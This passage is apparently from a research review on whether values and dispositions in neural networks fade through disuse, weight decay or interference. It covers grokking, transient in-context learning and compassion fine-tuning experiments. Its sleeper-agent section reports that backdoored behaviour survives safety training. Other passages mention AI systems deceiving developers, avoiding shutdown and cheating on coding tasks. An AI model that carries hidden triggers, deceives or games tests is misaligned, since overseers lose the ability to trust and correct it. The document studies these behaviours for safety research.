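Wider networks did better on data that only memorisation could solve, but they did not consistently do better on data that only copying could solve. The slower fading in wider networks therefore probably came from less competition for capacity rather than a better ability to copy. The researchers ran each setting only twice, and none of the networks was a language model.

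### A model in which fading needs decay

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, reached a seemingly opposite result with a simpler model. It has one part that copies from the prompt and another that memorises, and it adds up their log-odds for the answer. Write w for the strength of the copying part. Once the network has learned to copy, its loss is approximately

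c e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of the weight penalty on w, and c measures how much error the memorised answers would leave on their own. Without a penalty, a larger w always reduces the loss a little more, so copying never fades. With a penalty, w settles where the two forces balance, at c e^(−w) = λw. As the network memorises more, c shrinks and so does w.

The table works this out for λ = 0.001. It assumes that a memorised label contributes nothing for new items, where chance is 50%.

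| Log-odds from memory | Copying strength w | Correct on familiar items | Correct on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 4.6 | 1.7 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 9.2 | 0.09 | 99.99% | 52% |

Training uses only familiar items, and performance on them improves throughout. The ability to handle new items almost disappears, even though copying never caused an error. Once the rival strategy removes the benefit of copying, the penalty shrinks the weights that copying depends on.

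The two studies' results agree on which penalties matter. When Nguyen and Reddy trained a real one-layer transformer, copying faded only if they penalised the attention part more heavily than the MLP part. In the earlier experiments, penalising the MLP layers helped stop the fading, but penalising the attention layers did not. The results differ for networks with no penalty, where copying faded in one study but not in the other.

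A likely reason is that the simple model keeps the two strategies separate. Memorisation can't change w directly, and a copied answer is always right, so the gradient never weakens copying. In the larger transformers, both strategies used the same 64-dimensional layers, so learning one could overwrite part of the other. Singh and colleagues also suggest that copying never matches the prompt perfectly, because attention spreads over several positions instead of selecting one. Both strategies can still get every answer right, but the loss also depends on the probability given to the right answer, which could favour memory over a long run. Nguyen and Reddy add that a penalty on a whole complex network can affect its parts in ways that are hard to separate.

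If that is right, a redundant ability can fade because decay removes it once it no longer helps, or because a competing ability that shares its weights displaces it. Warning the courier isn't another way to repair the schedule, so learning to schedule well doesn't make the warning redundant in the same sense. The warning never contributed to the score, which corresponds to c = 0 from the start in the simple model. In that case, w shrinks at the rate of ordinary decay, or stays constant if λ is zero.

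### Strategies that cooperate and compete

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a network with only two attention layers to see how the change happens. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label. The network eventually settled on a mixed strategy, using its memory to decide which of the two labels in the prompt was correct. The researchers told the strategies apart by swapping the two labels, because a network that copies gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label it saw in training.

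The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. The first layer's attention heads linked each label to the character before it before the switch, which copying requires, but afterwards they passed on information about the label itself. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through, the network's behaviour stopped changing too.

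Much of the machinery for copying was therefore still there after the ability had gone. That machinery had also helped the ability to appear. Networks trained only on data that required copying got stuck for a long time, but learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had finished the switch.

The machinery doesn't always stay reusable, though. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network only on prompts where copying couldn't work, and checked at different stages whether its second layer could support copying. It could after about 10 to 32 million prompts, but not later. A disposition might similarly be easy to restore soon after its expression fades, but harder once training has specialised the parts it shared with other skills.

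Singh and colleagues describe the contest with a small mathematical model. Let A measure how far copying is from being perfectly learned, and B the same for its rival. The loss is

(A + μ) × B + a penalty for having both

where μ is a small disadvantage of copying. Copying is faster to learn, so A soon reaches zero. If μ is 0.1, the loss is then still 0.1 × B, and training can reduce it by learning the rival. As the rival grows, the penalty for having both pushes copying out. If μ is zero, the loss is already zero once copying is perfect, so nothing drives the rival's growth.

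To test this directly, the researchers trained networks on prompts in which the matching character was exactly the same image as the one to label, which should remove the disadvantage. In-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one, even though memorisation could still have solved the task. Having a rival available therefore doesn't by itself displace an ability that is already in place and works just as well. But the networks kept using copying, so the test doesn't show what happens to an ability that does nothing for the task.

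*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers another explanation for the fading, a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. It reports fading even in one-layer networks that never form the usual copying circuit. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) recounts an explanation based on accuracy, in which copying works better for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples to remember them.

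*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more radical explanation, in which a network heads towards memorising its training tasks from the beginning. A rough, early version of the memorised solution happens to work on new tasks too, but it loses this generality as further training fills in the details. On this account, the general behaviour was only an early stage of the specialised one, so no separate ability went unused. This explanation fits poorly with a disposition learned from human text over a whole pretraining run, unless post-training turns that disposition into something narrower.

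### How grokking clears out memorised answers

Networks can also lose memorised answers after learning a general rule. In grokking, a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then learns to solve those too after much more training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network eventually learned to represent numbers as rotations and combine them with trigonometry, using five frequencies.

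This made it possible to measure the two solutions separately. If the network still answers the training examples well after researchers remove those five frequencies from its output, it must be relying on memory. The measurements divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the training data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the examples and didn't use the rule |
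| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the rule, but still failed on new examples |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappeared, and it began to solve new examples |

During the clean-up, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay removed the memorised answers once a complete rule with smaller weights could replace them. Their networks didn't grok this task without weight decay or some other regularisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still describes grokking this way.

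The memorised answers were always correct on the training examples, but the network could now get the same result with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Suppose a general rule needs weights whose squares add up to 540, while memorisation needs 18 per example. Memorising 100 training examples would bring the sum to 1,800, so weight decay favours the rule. With 20 examples the sum is only 360, so weight decay favours memorisation. The two sums are equal at 30 examples.

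The theory predicts that a network could lose a general ability just because its training data shrank, and Varma and colleagues confirmed this. They trained networks on the full set of additions until they made no errors, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the other additions dropped to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay multiplies the penalty on both solutions by the same factor.

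Ungrokking is worrying because none of the training data was new and none of it contradicted the rule. However, the rule still gave the right answer to every remaining example, and memorization replaced it by producing the same answers more efficiently. A disposition could be lost in this way if training exercised it only in a few repetitive situations that a narrower habit could handle. If the tasks didn't involve the disposition at all, a narrower habit couldn't replace it by producing the same behavior more efficiently.

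*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that once a network with weight decay has fitted its training data, further training approximately minimizes the size of the weights while preserving the fit. The smallest weights that fit the data would not include a disposition that makes them larger without improving the fit. So in such a network, disuse combined with decay should eventually remove a disposition, even if nothing competes with it. The proof does not establish how long this would take in a language model, and long reinforcement learning rarely reaches zero error on the training data.

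### Disputes about the clean-up

Weight decay may not be essential to grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without any weight decay, in networks whose weights kept growing, and argues that this contradicts the clean-up account. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, also produced grokking without decay, by starting from unusually large weights and holding their overall size constant. Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete because grokking can occur without decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without decay tends to be slower.

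If so, setting decay to zero would slow the removal of redundant abilities but might not stop it. But that built-in preference acts through the task's gradient, so it can move strength from one solution to another but can't move a weight that receives no gradient.

Clauw and colleagues also describe a late phase in which a network with 250 hidden neurons appeared to simplify further. Groups of neurons came to carry less information in combination and more that was duplicated across neurons, while accuracy on new examples improved. They interpret this as the network dropping connections that the rule doesn't need. The measure is indirect, the network was very small, and they call their findings preliminary.

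*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) tested the role of decay more directly by changing it after a network had grokked a bracket-matching task. With decay off, the network kept its ability. With decay on, it continued to compress its internal representation of the solution, but its answers changed little. This supports the idea that decay rearranges or removes whatever training on the task doesn't maintain, and that an ability in use can persist without decay.

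Weight decay sometimes helps preserve a general ability. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained networks long after they had generalised, and their accuracy on new examples eventually fell. Adding weight decay reduced this drop in one of the two kinds of network. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found a similar late collapse that depended on the amount of weight decay. An ability can therefore fail after looking stable for a long time, and removing weight decay is not a reliable way to protect it.

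### Behaviours whose trigger never returns

Behaviours that depend on a trigger provide the cleanest test of disuse in language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise, then put them through standard safety training. The bad behaviour often survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it was most persistent in the largest models. It could also survive adversarial training, in which trainers try to provoke bad behaviour and penalise it.

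While the cue is absent, the behaviour does not appear, so training neither rewards nor punishes it. These behaviours survived anyway, which is good evidence that an unused behaviour can outlast an ordinary amount of further training.

Hidden behaviours may survive disuse because their triggers rely on components that the model also uses for other tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a study of models that switch languages when a trigger appears in the input. The attention heads that respond to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally track the output language. Training that uses the model's languages would then also maintain much of the hidden behaviour.

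*Conditional misalignment* also covers triggers that nobody planted. Common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model well behaved in most contexts but still misaligned in some that training didn't test. These conditional behaviours resemble a disposition more closely than behaviours with planted triggers do, because the model acquired them as a side effect of its data.

An idle behaviour can also be hard to detect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) first trained models on documents that describe pairs of behaviours together, and then trained them to show only one behaviour of a pair. The other behaviour then appeared 49 to 93% of the time, compared with at most 10% after training on a different behaviour. In one case, some documents paired a "rubberduck" style with discouraging friendships, and others paired whisky recommendations with discouraging friendships. Training the model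 on the style also made it recommend whisky. A disposition that tests don't detect after long training may therefore still return after a little of the right training.

Learners can lose a behaviour very quickly when the reward opposes it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) taught simple simulated learners to follow human norms of conduct, then rewarded them only for completing tasks, which in those situations meant breaking the norms. In networks that did not rehearse what they had learned from humans, the probability of a violation rose from below 0.001 to at least 0.999. At the highest learning rate, the reversal was visible by the time each situation had come up about 0.35 times on average. In networks that rehearsed all of their earlier experience, the probability of a violation stayed at or below 0.0001. This is a clear case of displacement. The result can be very different when the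 relevant situation never comes up, as with the sleeper agents.

### How far implanted behaviours resemble concern for others

Researchers implanted the sleeper behaviours deliberately and trained them until they were reliable. A disposition that appears 30% of the time needs to weaken less before it stops making a difference. A sleeper behaviour is also triggered by a distinctive cue that is absent from most later training. Concern for others responds to ordinary things like pain, danger and worry, which come up in many tasks, so it is more exposed to interference.

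The method researchers use to implant a behaviour can also affect the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that others had fine-tuned to follow hidden decision rules. The models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Preference training could install the same rules with much less damage. Wang and colleagues were studying tools for finding hidden behaviours and didn't measure persistence, but their results suggest that a behaviour installed by narrow training differs from one that a model picked up from human text.

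Some of the differences make concern for others look less fragile. Pretraining exercises it in a huge variety of texts, whereas an implanted behaviour usually comes from one narrow set of examples. Narrow lessons can also fade, as what models learned from benchmark questions did in Bordt and colleagues' experiments. If a narrow behaviour with a single trigger can survive safety training, a broad disposition should be able to survive a similar period of disuse.

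The sleeper experiments are much weaker evidence about the courier case, where the occasion keeps coming up and the response never affects the reward. They also involved far less training after the behaviour was in place than the longest reinforcement learning runs now do. That difference could matter, because copying in the small networks looked secure at 500,000 steps but faded later in the same kind of run.

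## What happened to values already instilled in language models

The sleeper experiments tracked implanted behaviours that depend on a trigger. Other teams have instilled a value in a language model, trained it further on something else, and measured how much of the value was left.

### Compassion after helpfulness and coding training

Brazilek and Seawell work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that tries to make AI systems care about animals. They started with a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights that was not yet an assistant. It had gone through pretraining and then mid-training, which is extra training on selected documents before post-training. Its mid-training documents were 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion towards animals.

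They then trained four copies of this model on data that wasn't about animals. Two copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each, one on general requests such as brainstorming and summarising, the other on programming problems. The other two learned by reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts each, again one on general requests and one on programming.

The main test, ANIMA, consists of requests for advice in situations that affect animals. Another language model judges each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animals' interests, offers a less harmful option or explains the trade-offs. A second test, MORU, covers moral uncertainty more broadly.

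| Model | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | MORU, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training only | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| Then helpfulness, supervised | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Then coding, supervised | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Then helpfulness, reinforcement | 15.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Then coding, reinforcement | 30.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

An earlier version of the paper gave 18.7% and 32.0% for the two reinforcement learning models. The newer figures come from the same 30 English questions for every model.

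Supervised training on general requests lowered the model's ANIMA score by about 25 points. The small gain from training on coding could be due to chance. In one question, a farmer asks what to do about several hundred wild horses that are ruining his pastures. The model trained on general requests recommended shooting them and building fences, and gave a price per horse. The model trained on coding also listed culling first, but it mentioned the ethical problems and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

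All the later training was in English, but it also affected answers in other languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 32 points in English and by 26 points in the other languages. Brazilek and Seawell conclude that mid-training stores compassion deep in the model, in representations that all its languages share. But a habit can carry over between languages too. A model that learns from English examples to give short, practical answers will probably do the same in Hebrew, even if its representation of animal suffering hasn't changed.

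The results on general moral reasoning are less reliable. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points on the 67 English MORU questions, but scored 51.2% to the helpfulness model's 52.3% on the full set in English, Malay and Hindi. Brazilek and Seawell attribute this mainly to Hindi, because the coding model answered in Hindi more often and answers in Hindi got lower marks. However, the two runs also differ on the English questions, where the coding model led by only 2.8 points in the three-language run. If it had led by 25.5 points there too, it would have finished about 6 points ahead overall, despite its Hindi results.

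### Does the pattern point to interference?

Supervised training on code did not measurably reduce compassion. If disuse alone removed it, training on code should have reduced it at least as much as helpfulness training did, because programming problems seldom mention animals, while requests for stories or ideas sometimes do.

Interference explains this more easily. The inner-product rule implies that training mostly changes behaviour on text that activates similar features, and a general request resembles an ANIMA question far more than a programming problem does. Brazilek and Seawell favour an explanation of this kind, though they did not measure gradients or features. They cite Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on code weakened a model's safety training less than fine-tuning on general chat or helpfulness data did.

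If most of the general examples gave practical answers without considering anyone's welfare, imitating them may also have taught the model to leave compassion out. Compassion might last much longer if training never affected the way the model gives advice.

Weight decay can't explain the loss. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, it shrinks a weight by at most about one part in 8,000 over a supervised run of 250 steps.

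The comparison doesn't isolate compassion, though, because ANIMA scores also depend on how well a model answers questions. The general examples were of uneven quality, and 2 of 20 answers from the helpfulness model, which was trained on them, were incoherent or garbled. ANIMA's control questions check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't suffer. The helpfulness model's score on these fell from 56% before the training to 22%, while the coding model scored 78%. So the general examples may have damaged the model broadly, and the coding model may have lost some compassion but made up for it with better answers. Training another copy on mathematics or random web text could have helped to separate these explanations.

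Each combination of data and method also had only one model. The significance tests compare the models' answers question by question, so they show that these particular models differ, but a second run on the same data might turn out differently.

Interference from similar text is a weaker explanation for the reinforcement learning results, because even training on coding data halved the compassion score. The rewards came from models that predict human preferences, with a different reward model for each kind of data, so the training did not reward task success alone. A reward model that gives lower scores to unrequested remarks about animals would penalise compassion directly. Both models trained with reinforcement learning also scored only 26 to 28% on MORU in three languages, about half the supervised models' scores, so the damage may have been more general.

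### Two models that ended up alike

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two ways of instilling compassion in a Llama assistant. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents linking concern for animals with good outcomes, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows their scores on an earlier, 26-question version of ANIMA.

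| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first copy lost 29 points and then recovered 4, while the second gained 11. Disuse can't explain a gain, so the unrelated instructions must have changed how the models answered. Both copies ended up at a similar level, probably because they learned the same way of answering from the same instructions. In another comparison, a control model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, so a score of about 50% doesn't require much compassion training.

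Some of the value lasted. Models trained on the animal documents were also more compassionate towards humans than the urban density models, and stayed so after unrelated fine-tuning. The documents never mentioned humans, so concern for animals and concern for people may share some features. However, this test had only 15 questions.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning with an AI's feedback did not. The two studies got opposite results for reinforcement learning even though both used the same kind of algorithm and scored general answers with an OpenAssistant reward model. The heavy losses in the later study are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

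### Hundreds of millions of tokens without practice

In much larger experiments, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of stories about AI systems that faced a temptation, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, and behaved well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of similar situations, each with two possible actions. The model trained on these stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On a separate set of questions with no matching stories, the figures were 6% and 40%.

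Most of this difference survived post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens followed by preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, and the model trained without them did so 34% of the time. The post-training included many safety examples, mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, so this result doesn't show the effect of disuse alone.

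Tice and colleagues then ran something closer to a test of disuse. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, none of which was meant to maintain the good effect of the stories or the effect of post-training. Neither effect wore off noticeably, and the models generally made bad choices at the same rate as before this training.

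This is some of the best available evidence that a value can survive disuse in a language model. It would be stronger if the multiple-choice questions had been new, because training on material a model already knows changes it only slightly. Answering the questions also gave the models practice with the test's format. A disposition to volunteer a warning might not have lasted as well as a preference between two listed options.

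Training that opposed the value removed it much more easily. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them developed emergent misalignment, and the good stories did not consistently protect against it.

It isn't clear why these values lasted while compassion towards animals did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that documents have a less lasting effect on a model that is already an assistant. But Brazilek and Seawell started from a model that wasn't an assistant, and it still lost compassion. The amount of text may matter more. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, roughly a thousand times as much text as in the animal documents. Most of the benefit survived even when they added only 500 million tokens of stories, in the last 1% of training before post-training.

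### Fading, or never spreading?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of this experiment with a reasoning model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems behave well, a second trained on the same number of documents in which they behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

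On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the three models still differed in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on questions without matching stories. (The post's introduction says the effects of the bad stories near their subject tended to disappear during reasoning training, which is hard to reconcile with its later results.) In tests of ordinary conversation, the models trained on good and bad stories mostly scored alike. They were also indistinguishable on average when acting as agents, for example in coding tasks they could pass only by cheating.

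Reinforcement learning may have removed the stories' effect on conversation, or the stories may never have had one. Suppose the models trained on good and bad stories both scored 80% in conversation after reinforcement learning. If they had scored 70% and 50% beforehand, the effect of the stories would have faded. If both had scored 60%, the stories would never have affected conversation. Only comparing the models just after mid-training, before reinforcement learning, could distinguish the two cases.

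OpenAI says the effect weakens with distance from the stories. Several results fit this description better than they fit a gradual loss during training. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on good stories kept its multiple-choice score or lost only a little, while the score of the model trained on bad stories rose and then fell. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on bad stories did better than the one trained on good stories, and both did better than the model trained on neither. The researchers suggest that any text about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more prominent for a model, whichever way the stories end.

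The changes during reinforcement learning are just as relevant to disuse. Scores improved in six of the seven conversation tests, including the one about well-being, even though the training tasks were mathematics, code and reasoning. The exception was a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. These gains don't show that the models cared more, because better reasoning may have helped them work out the right answer or recognise that they were being tested. They are still evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on such tasks soon makes models behave worse in general. However, OpenAI's study of beneficial traits found no significant gains from rewarding general helpfulness alone.

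### When values move during post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, through post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. This measure is crude because it treats economic and cultural objections to immigration as the same position.

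Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early. When a Llama model was trained on real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the run. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, became only 0.01 more likely to be neutral and 0.15 more likely to be supportive. Both datasets mainly teach models to follow instructions, but their example answers also contain opinions, which the models learned.

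Preference optimisation, which came next, changed the models' answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in standard datasets often differ in style or tone but seldom in the position they take. Training on them therefore did little to favour one position over another.

The positions still moved a little. Across three topics and three training methods, most changes in probability were 0.2 or less, and the largest was 0.27. Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations. Random drift would probably have made them more common in some cases, so the shift looks more like a weak but consistent effect of the data.

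To test whether the positions had become fixed, Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. One training method then raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, while another, which includes a KL penalty, hardly changed it. So the earlier positions had mostly lasted because the standard data put little pressure on them, and they could still change a great deal when the data favoured one side.

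### Refusals that disappear and return

Researchers have studied the loss of refusals for longer than the loss of compassion. In 2023, as Brazilek and Seawell recount, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten examples designed for the purpose could break a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it too. The harmless datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, and Dolly was also the source of the general requests in the compassion experiment.

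*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation for such losses. Supervised fine-tuning makes the answers in its examples more probable and the answers the model would otherwise have given less probable. If a model always refuses in the same words, its safe behaviour depends on a few tokens, so training that makes those tokens less probable does more damage than it would if the refusals varied.

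In the simplest version of the theory, training on one token affects only that token. The part of the change that doesn't depend on the new examples is then proportional to

−s Σ pᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ qᵢ²

In this expression, s is the probability of a safe answer, pᵢ is the share of safe answers that begin with token i, and qᵢ is the same share for unsafe answers. Suppose the model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If every safe answer starts with the same one of those tokens, the result is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the safe answers are spread evenly over the same ten tokens, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The tendency of safe answers to disappear is therefore about eleven times as strong when they all start with the same token. The full theory also accounts for how strongly each token's gradient overlaps with the others.

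The researchers taught models with 2 and 8 billion weights to answer dangerous requests safely, using four sets of answers that ranged from one fixed template to many different styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or the Alpaca dataset. In both cases, the models that had learned from narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety.

This may help explain why compassion faded so quickly in the animal experiments. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" to strengthen the lesson. If the theory also applies to compassion learned from ordinary human writing, that compassion should be harder to lose because the writing is more varied.

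Huang and colleagues also found that training can still affect a model after the behaviour it taught has been lost. They taught models a behaviour, then reversed it with other training until the models scored close to the original model. When they taught the behaviour again, the models that had first trained on it longest relearned it fastest. The same thing happened with safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews.

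The models in this test scored similarly before relearning, but they had kept different amounts of what they learned earlier. A compassion score of 15.4% therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the features behind compassion or only stopped expressing them. None of the teams looked inside their models to find out. Brazilek and Seawell could have asked the helpfulness model directly whether the wild horses could suffer, or measured how many examples it needed to become compassionate again.

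### Instilled values and older ones

As with the sleeper behaviours, researchers implanted most of these values, so their loss may be weak evidence about dispositions from pretraining. An unmodified Llama model scored only 10.2% on the earlier version of ANIMA. Most of the compassion that Brazilek and Seawell measured therefore probably came from the 3,000 documents, and later training may have removed what those documents added without affecting older dispositions.

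The few results on values that nobody deliberately instilled are more encouraging. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the untouched Llama model's score rose to between 17% and 20%, probably because it got better at answering questions. OpenAI's model without any stories generally did better in conversation tests as reasoning training went on. In both cases, better answers could have hidden a small loss of concern.

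Most of these models were small, and the supervised runs in the compassion experiment lasted only 250 steps. If compassion can drop by 25 points in so few steps, something other than slow fading is causing the drop. To show slow fading, a run would have to be longer and avoid directly changing how the model gives advice.

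## How much training each route would need

Most of the experiments in which old behaviour survived were short. A disposition that lasts through a few hundred steps might still fade in a much longer run, as copying did in the small networks. We can estimate how long a run would have to be for weight decay or random drift to cause this, because both depend on a few settings that some developers publish.

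### Published settings

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one of the longest documented runs, in which the R1-Zero model learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, in 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005. They say this is 3.5 times as much training as an earlier study of prolonged training used.

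Shorter runs use similar learning rates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a small model from the open OLMo 2 family in two stages of 2,604 steps each. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives learning rates of 0.0000003 and 0.0000004 for larger models in that family. *Omni-Thinker* (2025), which trained on several kinds of task together, used 0.000001. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) used the same rate, as did *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) for the weights it trained with AdamW.

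The last column of the table multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps. This is roughly the furthest AdamW could move a weight if every step moved it in the same direction.

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Furthest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 0.000003 | 10,400 | 0.031 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 0.0000005 | 7,400 | 0.0037 |
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 0.0000005 | 5,208 | 0.0026 |
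| *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* | 0.000001 | 200 | 0.0002 |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | 0.000001 | 35 | 0.000035 |

Weight decay tends to be weaker in these recipes than in pretraining, where a coefficient of 0.1 has become a common default, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Khatri and colleagues used 0.01, as did *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* turned decay off. Khatri and colleagues also used 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the run's projected success rate from 52% to 61%. That setting makes the token probabilities more accurate but doesn't determine how precisely the software stores the weights.

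Frontier laboratories disclose much less. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models, and that the computing power for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. We can't convert that increase into a number of training steps, because a developer can also use computing power for longer attempts, larger batches or a larger model, all of which Khatri and colleagues tried.

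### One run of 10,000 steps

Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps with a learning rate η of 0.000001, and a disposition depends on an idle weight of 0.02, a plausible typical size.

With a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, each step removes one ten-millionth of the weight. The whole run removes 0.1%, and the half-life is about 6.9 million steps. Rounding to 32 bits hardly changes this estimate, because the shrinkage per step is just over the gap between adjacent stored values near 0.02. With λ at 0.01, as in the earlier example, rounding cancels the decay completely.

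For random steps of size η, the square-root rule gives a drift of about 0.0001, or 0.5% of the weight. AdamW averages recent gradients, which makes each random step smaller than η but also makes neighbouring steps more alike. Over a long run, these two effects cancel.

If every step went in the same direction, the weight would move by 0.01, which is half its size. Real gradients are rarely this consistent. If a weight's average gradient is only 1% of its typical gradient, the consistent part of the movement is 0.0001, no larger than the random part.

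| What moves the weight | Change in 10,000 steps | Share of the weight | Steps to change it by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay, λ = 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.1% | 6.9 million |
| Decay, λ = 0.01 | None after rounding | 0% | Never |
| Random directions, no decay | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 100 million |
| One constant direction | 0.01 | 50% | 10,000 |

In the courier example, losing 0.1% of the danger feature's contribution would lower the 30% warning rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. If the warning depended on three idle weights in a row, the rate would drop by about 0.14 points. Neither decay nor drift could plausibly remove a disposition in a run like this.

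### Where the ranking changes

Drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so decay eventually overtakes it. For a weight of 0.02 and a λ of 0.1, this happens after 250,000 steps, when drift and decay have each changed the weight by 2.5%. The learning rate multiplies both effects equally, so it doesn't affect how many steps this takes as long as the total decay is still small.

The learning rate determines whether weight decay or random drift matters by then. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a rate of 0.0004 to pretrain a model with a billion weights and 0.000001 for its reinforcement learning. At the higher rate, with a weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1, an idle weight halves in about 17,000 steps, and random drift over 10,000 steps would exceed the weight itself. The reinforcement learning rate is 400 times lower, so the pretraining figures are a poor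 guide to what reinforcement learning does to an idle weight.

The ranking also changes when a disposition depends on many weights. For example, the warning signal from the section on drift adds up 1,000 weights of 0.02. Decay shrinks all of them by the same fraction, so the signal loses 0.1% over 10,000 steps, while random drift changes it by only about 0.016%. Decay overtakes drift after 250 steps, although both effects are tiny.

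A constant push works much faster than either of the other two routes. With λ at 0.1, it moves a weight of 0.02 about 500 times as fast as decay does. At the run lengths developers have published, the main danger is therefore that the training tasks consistently push weights in a direction that happens to weaken the disposition.

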